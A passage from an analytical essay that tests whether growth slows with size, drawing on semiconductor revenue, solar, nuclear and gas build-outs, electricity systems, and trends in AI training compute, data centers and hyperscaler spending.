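| 1975–2000 | 16.1% | $204 billion |
| 2000–2020 | 3.9% | $439 billion |
| 2020–2025 | 12.6% | $796 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | about 126% | $1.8 trillion |

The growth rate for 1975 to 2000 comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade group of American chip makers, as quoted in Pitcher's *Ball of confusion*. The National Academies give the SIA's total for 2000, and the SIA's *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase 6.5% to $439 billion in 2020* gives the total for 2020. None of these figures is adjusted for inflation, which was much higher in the first period, so the slowdown after 2000 was smaller in real terms than it looks.

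Pitcher says growth slowed because semiconductors had become a mature industry, and mature industries grow slowly. That explanation seemed reasonable at the time, and it is close to what Burns found in older industries. But a forecast of the 2020s based on it would have been badly wrong.

Hutcheson offers an explanation that can also account for the later recovery. Until about 2019, chip makers competed mainly on cost, so buyers received most of the benefit of better technology through lower prices. Integrated circuit sales grew by 4.4% a year from 1995 to 2019, then by 20.7% a year from 2019 to 2026 (the 2026 figure is a forecast). The number of chips sold did not rise nearly as much, but customers had begun paying more for each chip, especially AI chips. Weak demand after the dot-com crash of 2001 also held back revenue at the start of the slow period.

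Slow revenue growth could eventually have slowed the technology too. Research effort had grown by about 7% a year on average since the early 1970s, and chip companies fund most of it from sales. If effort kept growing at that rate after 2000 while sales grew by 4% a year, research must have taken a rising share of revenue, which can't go on forever. The AI boom has eased this constraint for now.

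### The fastest growth came at record size

In 2025 the semiconductor industry had one of its strongest years ever, with sales rising 26.2% to $795.6 billion. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a nonprofit that collects sales data from chip companies, published these figures in *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796 billion* (2026). Growth in 2026 has been much faster. *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (Chen, 2026) reports third-quarter sales of $517.7 billion, 24.1% more than in the second quarter.

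WSTS now expects global semiconductor sales of $1.8 trillion in 2026 and about $2.6 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026). Its earlier forecast for 2026, in *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches 1T in 2026*, was $975 billion, a little over half the new figure, even though it already assumed strong growth of just over 25%.

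Memory would account for almost four fifths of the industry's growth. EconoTimes reports that WSTS expects memory sales to grow 345% and pass $1 trillion. AI servers need a lot of memory, including a fast and expensive type that sits next to the AI chip. In August the research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that revenue from non-memory chips would grow 22%, from $589 billion to $718 billion. The later WSTS figures imply growth of nearly 40%. Either rate is fast for an industry of this size, but much lower than the industry's total growth rate.

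Higher memory prices are responsible for much of the boom. Gartner cites an unexpectedly strong memory pricing cycle, and spending on factory equipment also suggests this. In July SEMI (2026), the trade association for chip manufacturing, forecast that equipment sales would rise 23.2% in 2026, and it has since reported that equipment makers billed 45% more in the third quarter than a year earlier. But chip revenue was growing about three times as fast, and new machines take time to install, so factories' output can't have grown nearly as much as chip revenue.

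The early 1990s are a warning that if manufacturers add too much memory capacity, prices could fall sharply and industry revenue could shrink even while AI companies install more chips than ever. That drop in revenue would wrongly suggest that AI computing had stopped growing, just as the current surge in revenue exaggerates its growth. While memory is expensive, part of AI developers' extra spending covers higher prices and adds no computing power.

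NVIDIA's growth owes less to memory prices, and it conflicts even more directly with the size rule. It sped up after three years that could easily have led a forecaster to conclude that the company was slowing as it grew. Revenue grew 126% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024, 114% in the next and 65% in the one after that, when it reached $216 billion. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, and sales of data center products grew 110%.

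Companies with sales above $50 billion very rarely grow by more than 45% in a year, but NVIDIA is on course to do so for the third year in a row. Its growth may soon slow somewhat. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that the company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter. That would be a 12% rise from the latest quarter, when revenue rose 20%.

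The revenue of TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's chips, has risen and fallen with demand. In dollars, it fell 9% in 2023, when sales of phones and personal computers were weak, then grew 30% in 2024 and 36% in 2025, to about $122 billion. The company was larger in both years of growth than in the year its revenue fell.

These examples rule out any general law that revenue growth must fall as an industry or company gets larger. They are weaker evidence that AI spending will continue to grow, because they aren't independent of that spending. NVIDIA's revenue comes largely from cloud companies and AI developers buying chips. If those customers cut back, NVIDIA, TSMC and the memory makers would all slow at once, whatever their size.

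### Applying the record to AI compute

The record of transistor counts is most relevant to improvement in computing per dollar, which is the smaller part of AI compute growth. It gives no reason to expect that improvement to slow just because the total is large, as long as research effort keeps rising. Even if research effort froze today, the effect by 2030 would probably be modest. AI chips' price-performance has been improving 1.49-fold a year. If further improvement became harder as quickly as it did for transistor density, four years of frozen effort would slow it to about 1.35-fold a year and leave buyers in 2030 with roughly 20% less computing per dollar than on the current trend. A physical limit like the one that stopped clock speeds from rising could slow improvement more, but forecasters would have to look for it by studying the engineering, as Moore did in 1975.

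Most of the growth in frontier AI compute comes from spending, and chip revenue is the closer parallel to that spending. Chip revenue grew slowly when the industry was a quarter of its present size and fastest after it passed half a trillion dollars, because customers wanted more chips and were willing to pay more for them.

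## Did energy build-outs slow as they grew?

Energy researchers treat the idea that growth slows with size as close to a formal law. In 2009 Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh, who worked on long-term scenarios at the oil company Shell, argued in *Nature* that new energy technologies grow in two stages. A technology first grows exponentially, at about 26% a year, or tenfold a decade, until it supplies about 1% of the world's energy. It then grows linearly, with the world adding roughly the same amount each year, until it settles at some share of the market. They drew this pattern from the history of sources such as oil, nuclear power and liquefied natural gas.

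Linear growth is a much sharper slowdown than the size rule. When yearly additions are constant, the percentage growth rate halves each time the total doubles, so 26% a year becomes 13% at twice the size and 6.5% at four times. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. If chip makers kept adding as much computing power each year as they did in 2025, the stock would be 3.7 times as large after four years, compared with 81 times if it kept tripling.

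### The reasoning behind the 1% rule

Kramer and Haigh explained the second stage partly by how long energy equipment lasts. Power plants and refineries run for 25 to 50 years, so owners replace only 2 to 4% of them in a typical year. Once a new technology is large enough to supply most of those replacements, it can grow faster only by displacing working plants that their owners have already paid for.

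Their other reason was industrial capacity. If a technology will settle at 100 gigawatts (GW; one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor) and its plants last 30 years, replacing old plants will take about 3.3 GW of new ones a year. If capacity grew by 26% a year all the way to 100 GW, factories would have to produce 21 GW in the final year, and about five sixths of that manufacturing capacity would then be idle. Investors who expect this build fewer factories, so growth levels off earlier.

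AI chips have a milder version of the same problem. If the stock tripled every year up to its final size and chips lasted five years, output in the last year would be a little over three times the output needed to replace old chips. Chip factories can also switch to other products more easily than factories that make reactor vessels.

The threshold is a share of world energy, not an absolute amount. *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies* (Wilson, 2012) reports that world energy use grew almost tenfold in a century, so the amount of energy that makes up 1% also grew almost tenfold. The rule therefore describes a kind of saturation, but an odd one, because growth slows while 99% of the market is still left to capture.

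In a thread that Shell's *Can renewable deployment be exponential* (2020) quotes, the climate researcher Glen Peters objected that history doesn't show a switch to linear growth. He argued that older sources other than nuclear power are still growing exponentially, but more slowly because other sources crowd them out. On this view, renewables can keep growing exponentially past 1% if they displace fossil fuels. Exponential and linear growth are hard to tell apart for a mature source. At 2% a year, exponential growth adds 22% over ten years and linear growth adds 20%.

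### Fitting S-curves to energy technologies

Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2012), in *Future capacity growth of energy technologies*, looked for a size effect in a different way. They fitted logistic curves to the installed capacity of eight technologies, including coal power, nuclear power, oil refineries, cars and Danish wind turbines. They then compared each technology's final size, adjusted for the size of the energy system at the time, with the number of years it took to go from 10% to 90% of that size. The best fit was

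K = 25.74 × e^(0.15 Δt)

where K is the adjusted final size and Δt is the number of years. A technology that ended up ten times as large took about 15 years longer.

On a logistic curve, the log growth rate at the start is ln 81 / Δt, so a longer Δt means slower growth throughout. Worldwide, nuclear power had a Δt of 19 years, which implies early growth of 26% a year, the same as Kramer and Haigh's figure. Cars had a Δt of 64 years, which implies 7%. Grubler (2012) generalizes in *Grand Designs* that larger energy systems change more slowly.

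The fit is impressive for such different technologies, but it has only eight data points. Wilson and colleagues had to leave out solar power and worldwide wind power because both were still growing exponentially, so their final sizes couldn't be estimated reliably. A technology growing quickly toward a very large size would break the pattern, but the method can't include one until its growth slows. The finding is also that technologies that end up large tend to grow slowly from the beginning, not that a technology slows down when it passes a certain size.

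In *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (2021), Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues fitted S-curves to the growth of wind and solar power in each of the 60 largest electricity markets, which produce 95% of the world's electricity. For each curve, they recorded the growth rate at the steepest point, measured as the electricity the source added per year as a percentage of the country's total supply.

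| Source | Average peak rate | Fastest country | Fastest large country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 0.8% of supply a year | Ireland, 2.6% | United Kingdom, 1.5% |
| Solar | 0.6% of supply a year | Chile, 1.8% | Japan, 1.1% |

These figures come from Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, in which the same researchers explain their results. They were surprised to find that in most countries where wind or solar power was growing steadily, growth had already passed its fastest point. Countries that started later did not grow faster at their peak. The researchers suggest that whatever delayed those countries, such as weak institutions or little money, also held back their growth afterward.

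Only small countries had the very highest rates, but the variance effect alone could produce that, because a large country's rate averages over windy and calm regions and over helpful and obstructive local governments.

World solar growth has since outpaced nearly all of these national peaks. Solar output rose by 600 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to about 2,800 TWh, or just over 8% of the world's electricity, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The increase was at least 1.7% of total supply. The average national peak in the 2021 study was about a third of that, and Japan's was under two thirds. Many of the fitted curves probably put the turning point too early, as fitted S-curves often do.

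Energy modelers disagree about whether their scenarios assume growth that is too slow or too fast. Wilson and colleagues found that climate scenarios assumed slower growth than history supports, with nuclear power taking more than 85 years for growth that had once taken 19. Cherp and colleagues found the growth in scenarios too fast, since about a quarter of those that limit warming to 1.5 or 2 degrees had solar adding more than 3.3% of world electricity each year. Solar's record growth in 2025 was about half that rate.

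### Two decades of flat solar forecasts

For a long time, the main scenario in the International Energy Agency's (IEA) influential annual outlook assumed that the world would keep installing solar panels at about the current rate. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares successive outlooks with actual installations. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest data, then drew another nearly flat line. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) traces the pattern back to 2002.

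| IEA report | Expected solar additions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 outlook | Below the 2013 level (about 40 GW) until at least 2035 | 109 GW in 2019 |
| 2018 outlook | A decline to 90 GW a year by 2035 | Over 600 GW in 2025 |
| 2020 | A fall from 109 GW to just over 90 GW in 2020 | About 135 GW in 2020 |
| 2021 | 162 GW in 2022 | About 220 GW in 2022 |

The first two forecasts come from pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* and *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), and the other two from PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records*. The IEA presented its long-term outlooks as descriptions of what would follow from announced government policies, not as predictions. But governments kept adding policies and panels kept getting cheaper, so readers who used the outlooks as forecasts were far off. Additions in 2025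 were about 15 times those of 2013.

Extending the earlier trend would have been almost as bad. Yearly additions had grown from roughly 0.6 GW in 2003 to 40 GW in 2013, or about 52% a year. At that pace they would have reached about 6,000 GW in 2025, ten times the actual figure. Actual growth after 2013 averaged about 25% a year.

Solar power, another common counterexample to the idea that growth slows with size, did slow. Its log growth rate fell from 0.42 in the first period to 0.23 in the second, while the typical size of yearly additions rose about 32-fold. That gives a b of roughly 0.056, more than three times the value for pig iron and slightly above the 0.05 in the first worked example. If AI compute lost the same proportion of its growth rate as solar did, fivefold annual growth would slow to about 2.4-fold after a 32-fold increase. Two periods of a single industry can't establish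 that size was the cause, and subsidies in Germany and other countries had made growth unusually fast in the first period.

### How cheaper panels created new customers

Solar power grew for so long largely because panels became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them. Engineers usually describe this with a learning curve:

cost = c₀ × X^(−w)

Here X is cumulative capacity as a multiple of its starting value, c₀ is the starting cost and w is the strength of the effect. *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that the cost of installing solar power fell by 88% between 2010 and 2025, and puts total capacity at 2,393 GW. Capacity was about 40 GW in 2010, so it doubled almost six times, and cost fell by about 30% with each doubling, which makes w about 0.5. Cheaper panels also lead people to buy more of them, so the curve does not show how much of the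 fall in cost came from experience.

Each fall in the cost of solar panels opened a larger market. At first they made sense mainly on satellites and at remote sites. Subsidies then made them attractive for roofs in Germany and Japan, and by about 2020 solar was the cheapest new source of electricity in many countries.

The limit rule, g = k (1 − S/L), assumes a fixed ceiling L. If lower costs raise the ceiling in proportion to size S, S/L stays the same and so does the growth rate. For example, when size is 10 and the ceiling is 100, growth is at 90% of its maximum. If size rises to 100 and cheaper equipment raises the ceiling to 1,000, growth is still at 90% of its maximum, whereas a forecast that kept the ceiling at 100 would have predicted no further growth.

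The feedback weakens when something other than the cost of panels limits growth. Solar growth is limited because panels in the same region all produce electricity at the same time. A panel averages about 15% of its rated output over a year because of nights, clouds and winter. So if solar supplies 10% of a country's electricity over the year, it meets about two thirds of average demand in full sun, and if it supplies 15%, it meets all of that demand. Unless the country can store or export the surplus, another panel then adds almost nothing of value at midday, however cheap it is.

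### The fall of 2026

Every major forecaster expects solar installations to shrink in 2026. The IEA expects 547 GW, down 14% from 634 GW in 2025, according to *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026). The IEA has raised its 2025 figure from the 605 GW it reported in April. The research firm BloombergNEF expects a drop of about 15%, from 655 GW to 556 GW. SolarPower Europe, the industry's European trade group, forecast a drop of 8%, to 612 GW, according to pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW*. These figures are yearly additions, which correspond to chip sales. Total solar capacity, which corresponds to the stock of chips, will still grow by about a fifth.

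Growth had already been fading. By SolarPower Europe's counts, additions rose by almost 90% in 2023, 33% in 2024 and 11% in 2025.

China accounts for the whole decline. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) gives BloombergNEF's figures for China as 383 GW in 2025 and 243 GW in 2026. Subtracting these from the world totals leaves 272 GW and 313 GW for the rest of the world, an increase of 15%. In June 2025 China stopped guaranteeing a fixed price for new solar and wind power and moved to competitive auctions. S&P Global analysts note in Saur Energy's *Global solar additions set for first decline in 2026* that developers rushed to finish projects before the change. Part of the decline is therefore due to installations being brought forward into 2025.

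The policy change exposed an existing problem. Midday power prices have collapsed in Chinese provinces with many solar farms, and state-owned developers are postponing projects that would return less than about 6.5% a year. BloombergNEF sees the same signs of saturation in other large markets, where grid operators increasingly order solar farms to switch off and governments respond by slowing construction. It says 2026 is the first year in almost two decades in which solar forecasts have proved too optimistic. In August it still expected 649 GW of new solar capacity for the year.

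An earlier slump in China was temporary. World solar additions last fell in 2018, according to GlobalData's analysts in Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026). China had cut its solar subsidies in May 2018. Within seven years, additions were about six times as large.

This time forecasters expect only a partial recovery. The IEA forecasts 3.6 terawatts of new solar power between 2026 and 2031, or about 600 GW a year, according to Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*. It expects 632 GW to be added in 2030, almost exactly the 2025 figure. Given the IEA's record, another flat forecast from it is weak evidence by itself. But BloombergNEF, which in 2015 was predicting continued growth, now expects 658 GW in 2030, also about the same as in 2025.

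If they are right, solar power has entered the linear stage, and Kramer and Haigh may have predicted the timing well. World energy demand grew by 8 exajoules, or 1.3%, in 2025, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026), which puts the total at about 620 exajoules. Solar's 2,800 TWh is 10 exajoules, or 1.6% of that total. By the same method, solar passed 1% in about 2023, and additions peaked only two years later.

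However, the match depends on how solar electricity is counted. Some statisticians count a unit of it as the fuel that a fossil power plant would burn to produce it, which is about two and a half times as much energy. Counted that way, solar passed 1% in about 2019, and additions then rose more than fivefold before they peaked. The change in accounting moves the rule's answer by four years, which limits its use for something that grows as fast as AI computing. The slowdown also has a different cause from the ones Kramer and Haigh gave. Solar factories can produce far more panels than the world is buying, and the difficulty is finding customers for electricity at noon.

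### Build-outs that stopped suddenly

Some energy build-outs ended much more abruptly than solar power has slowed. The table compares three of them at their peak.

| Build-out | Peak | Share of national electricity at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | About 40 reactors ordered in 1973 | About 4% |
| French nuclear power | Eight reactors connected in 1981, about 7 GW | About 38% |
| US gas-fired power | Roughly 60 GW completed in 2002 | About 18% |

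American utilities ordered reactors because they expected electricity demand to keep growing by 7% a year, as it had for decades. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth dropped to about 2.4%. A reactor could take 12 years to plan and build, so a utility that ordered one in 1973 to meet demand in 1985 overestimated that demand by about 70%. Construction costs were also rising steeply as regulators tightened safety rules and projects ran late, and high interest rates made delays more expensive. Utilities eventually canceled about half of the roughly 250 reactors they had ordered. Orders began to collapse in 1974, five years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island made new ones even less likely.

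A forecaster who looked only at plants coming online would have thought the American nuclear industry was healthy long after customers had stopped ordering plants. Nuclear capacity rose by about 9 GW in 1974 and by almost 10 GW in 1985, 12 years after orders had peaked.

France's experience shows that the American nuclear program did not stop because of its size or its share of the market. In 1974 Prime Minister Pierre Messmer's government decided to replace oil with nuclear power, and the state-owned utility built reactors in large batches to a few standard designs. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from about 24% in 1980 to 75% in 1990. By then there was little left to replace, and the utility, like American utilities, had overestimated demand and had more capacity than it needed. Construction costs had also risen, but the program slowed mainly because it had nearly filled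 its market. Government policy had kept it going past the point where American utilities, facing similar costs and slowing demand, gave up.

The American gas boom was faster than either nuclear program. Gas turbines had become much more efficient, natural gas was cheap in the 1990s, and new rules let independent companies build power plants and sell electricity on wholesale markets. Developers completed roughly 10 GW of gas-fired capacity in 1999 and roughly 60 GW in 2002.

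Each developer planned as though it would be one of the few to build, and together they built far more than the market needed. Wholesale electricity prices fell. Enron, a large energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001, and lenders became wary of the whole sector. Natural gas prices more than doubled between the late 1990s and 2003, which made the new plants expensive to run. By 2006 yearly additions were less than a quarter of their peak, and several of the largest developers had gone bankrupt or were in the process of doing so.

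Gas-fired power still had plenty of room to grow in 2002. Its share of American electricity has since risen from 18% to around 40%, helped by cheap shale gas. The build-out stopped because developers had borrowed to build capacity several years before it was needed. That can happen at any size, although a larger boom needs more lenders and is therefore hit harder when they withdraw.

### Electricity systems that kept growing

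National electricity systems can grow quickly for decades after becoming very large. The US figures in the table come from the Census Bureau's historical statistics, and the Chinese figures from the National Bureau of Statistics.

| Country and period | Generation at the start | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1920–1930 | 57 TWh | 7.3% |
| United States, 1930–1940 | 115 TWh | 4.6% |
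| United States, 1940–1950 | 180 TWh | 8.0% |
| United States, 1950–1960 | 389 TWh | 8.1% |
| United States, 1960–1970 | 844 TWh | 6.9% |
| China, 2000–2010 | 1,356 TWh | 12.0% |
| China, 2010–2020 | 4,207 TWh | 6.3% |
| China, 2020–2024 | 7,779 TWh | 6.7% |

American electricity generation grew 29-fold in 50 years with hardly any slowing. Growth was fastest in the 1940s and 1950s and weakest in the decade of the Depression, when the system was small. Comparing the first decade with the last gives a b of less than 0.002.

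The mechanism resembled the one behind solar power. Utilities built ever larger and more efficient turbines, which lowered the price of electricity, and people used it for more things, first lighting, then factory motors, refrigerators and air conditioning. Around 1970 larger turbines stopped bringing much improvement, and soon afterward fuel prices jumped. Electricity became more expensive for the first time in generations, and demand growth fell by more than half within a few years. The system's size alone doesn't explain why growth slowed then, because the system had reached a record size in almost every year since 1920.

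China's record is more mixed. Growth halved after 2010, when generation was about three times its 2000 level. The slowdown could reflect a strong size effect, but it also coincided with a shift away from heavy industry after the 2000s boom in steel, cement and exports. Growth picked up slightly after 2020, even though China's system was by then the largest in the world by a wide margin. China overtook the United States in 2011 and has more than doubled its output since.

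Energy build-outs in both countries grew far more slowly than AI compute does. The training compute of frontier models grows about fivefold in a year. American utilities grew at 7% a year, which gave them about 24 years to train workers, build factories and find customers for each fivefold increase.

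## Has AI compute growth slowed as it has become larger?

Growth in the compute used for the largest AI training runs slowed around 2018, from roughly tenfold a year, by OpenAI's estimate, to four- or fivefold. The largest runs at that time used about 1/3,000 as much compute as the largest one known today. Growth in training compute has not clearly slowed since then, and growth in the spending that pays for AI chips has sped up.

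### The slowdown around 2018

In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated how much computing developers had used to train well-known AI systems. The amount doubled about every two years until 2012, and then every 3.4 months, or about 11.5-fold a year. Training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from October 2017, took 300,000 times as much computing as training AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. OpenAI credited most of the growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

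The trend ended around the time OpenAI described it. A 2021 post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training run had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten doublings. GPT-3 came out two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero and used only about twice as much compute.

Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, looked only at models that had used at least 10% as much computing as the previous record holder. A line with a bend in it fitted these models far better than a straight one. Lohn also pointed to the widening gaps between OpenAI's GPT models, which had gone from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. (GPT-5 followed after about 880 days, so the gaps have since stopped doubling.)

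Lohn attributed the slowdown to diminishing returns. On one set of programming problems, a model that cost $10 million to train would succeed about 64% of the time, a $100 million model 74%, and a trillion-dollar model only 91%. This effect does depend on size, because each tenfold increase in cost improves the success rate by less than the one before. But if it had been the main cause of the slowdown, growth should have kept slowing as training runs became thousands of times larger, and there is little sign that it did.

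Epoch AI tentatively suggests a different cause. Before 2018, AI experiments were small compared with existing hardware, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to pay for and build. On this account, growth slowed because developers had used up a one-time reserve of existing hardware, as in the limit rule, and then continued as fast as they could add new hardware.

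### Which models count as frontier models

The measured growth rate depends heavily on which models an analyst includes. Epoch AI calculated it in several ways in 2024.

| Models included | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× |
| Ten largest at the time of release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× |
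| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× |

Including two game-playing programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, lowers the estimated growth rate since 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year and raises the estimate for the years before 2018. Both programs used most of their compute to generate training data by simulating games, so they were far larger than anything else at the time. In 2022, Epoch AI used an even stricter definition of a large model and found growth of only 2.3 times a year between 2016 and 2022.

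Training compute for language models grew 9.5-fold a year because they started out much smaller than the largest AI systems and were catching up. Epoch AI dates their slowdown to about mid-2020, when they had reached the size of the largest models of any kind. Growth slowed because they had caught up, as happens with national economies, though data on language models alone would show only that growth slowed as they got larger. Compute for OpenAI's five flagship GPT models grew even faster, at 10.9-fold a year, also because they were catching up.

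More recent data show no further slowdown. Epoch AI now estimates that compute for the top language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Its central estimate was the same in 2024.

This is weaker evidence against the size rule than it seems, because the record since 2020 rules out only a very strong size effect. If growth averaged fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024 and had been slowing all along with b = 0.05, it would now have fallen to about 3.6 times a year. The average since 2020 would still be 4.6, well within Epoch AI's interval. With b = 0.2, the average would be 3.7, which is outside the interval.

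### The largest known training runs

Epoch AI also has little information about closed frontier models released after early 2025, which matter most for judging whether growth has slowed. The largest training run it knows of is that of Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their training compute, so the estimate of fivefold growth rests mainly on older models.

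When a developer doesn't disclose how much compute a training run used, analysts usually multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. In 2018, OpenAI assumed that fraction was a third and aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three. An error of that size hardly matters when measuring a 300,000-fold increase, but it does when measuring growth over a couple of years. Record training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and about fourfold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. If the Grok 4 estimate is off by up to a factor of two, the more recent rate could be anywhere from 3.0-fold to 5.4-fold a year.

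If the largest training run had continued to grow fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. It could perform roughly that many operations in three months if all of it were used to train one model at a third of its peak 16-bit speed. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether anyone has trained a model with that much compute.

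Data centers are easier to track than training runs because they are visible from above and need permits. According to Epoch AI, the largest one had the capacity of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, and the record has since doubled every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. For training compute at a single site to grow fivefold a year, runs would also have to get about 50% longer each year, which is close to how fast they have been lengthening.

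Known construction plans point to slower growth. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. The record for a single site would be about 6 million by then if it continued to double every seven months from November 2026. Companies may still announce or enlarge other sites, so 3.7 million is a lower bound for the 2028 record.

### Growth in chips

Growth in chip sales has slowed more clearly than growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that chip makers sell each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold per year after that. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. It may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since NVIDIA had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

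However, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. The shipments amounted to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than the largest data center holds.

A modest size effect would be hard to see in these data. Quarterly sales have grown about tenfold since the start of 2024. If b = 0.05, that increase would slow growth only from 2.5 to 2.2 times a year, and the timing of a single chip generation can easily hide a change that small.

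Epoch AI's two headline doubling times from 2026 measure different things, so they do not by themselves show that growth slowed. In January, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. In October, Epoch AI reported that new capacity, meaning the chips sold each quarter, was doubling every nine months. After a surge in sales, total capacity grows faster than sales for a while and then settles toward the same rate.

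Growth in total AI compute can slow even when chip purchases keep growing at the same rate. Suppose companies owned chips equal to 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, including 13 million bought that year. If purchases then grow 2.5-fold a year and nobody retires old chips, the total grows 2.9-fold in 2025, 2.6-fold in 2026 and 2.5-fold in 2027. Epoch AI's latest estimate, 2.6-fold growth in compute capacity in a year, fits this arithmetic.

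### Growth at individual labs

OpenAI has disclosed how much electric power its data centers can draw.

| End of year | Power capacity | Estimated H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million |

Epoch AI estimated the chip figures from the power figures. Power capacity roughly tripled in both years, and computing capacity grew about fourfold because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to media reports. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so spending would also roughly triple.

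Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending, which started from a smaller base than OpenAI's, has risen about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That was more than three times its spending in the first quarter, so growth sped up as spending got larger.

Anthropic's faster growth is more likely due to its faster revenue growth than to its smaller size. Its bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in 2025, and its log growth rate was about 0.29 higher, so if size explained the whole difference, b would be roughly 0.3. With a b that large, OpenAI's own growth would have fallen from threefold to about twofold after a single tripling, but its capacity tripled twice in a row.

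OpenAI's plans imply some slowing. Its internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. If that means 12 GW, its power capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year from 2025 to 2027, down from threefold. Plans can differ from results, though, and estimates for other labs are rough. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind could have had anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a range too wide to calculate a growth rate from.

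### Capital expenditure grew faster as it got larger

Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, own most of the world's AI chips. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* charts their spending since 2020. The growth rates below are calculated from its totals.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | |
| 2021 | $131 billion | 35% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | 21% |
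| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | 56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 73% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 87% |

The 2026 total must include some estimates because the year isn't over, but the growth rate has risen three years in a row while spending has grown fivefold. Under the size rule, it should have fallen. At the end of 2023, the same companies would have looked like a clear example of growth slowing with size, with rates of 35%, 21% and −3%.

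In October 2026 TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, estimated that the capital expenditure of nine companies, including ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, would grow 106% that year to $957 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Its earlier figures, for a group without ByteDance, imply growth of around 64% in 2024, and it put growth in 2025 at 65%.

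Part of the acceleration comes from higher prices. TrendForce expects AI server shipments to grow only 32% in 2026, and it links the rise in spending partly to expensive memory and to advance payments that secure scarce parts. Each server is more powerful than last year's, so computing power grows faster than the number of servers. However, a dollar buys less than it would at 2025's component prices.

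Rising component costs accounted for about $25 billion of the $190 billion that Microsoft planned to spend, according to TrendForce (2026). If the same share applied to all nine companies, their spending would have grown about 79% without the price increases, still faster than in either of the previous two years.

In August, TrendForce forecast that spending growth would slow to nearly 50% in 2027, and it attributed the slowdown to the larger base. Two months later it still expected growth to slow, but it raised its 2027 forecast to 60%, even though its estimate of 2026 spending had also gone up.

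### How well did people forecast training compute?

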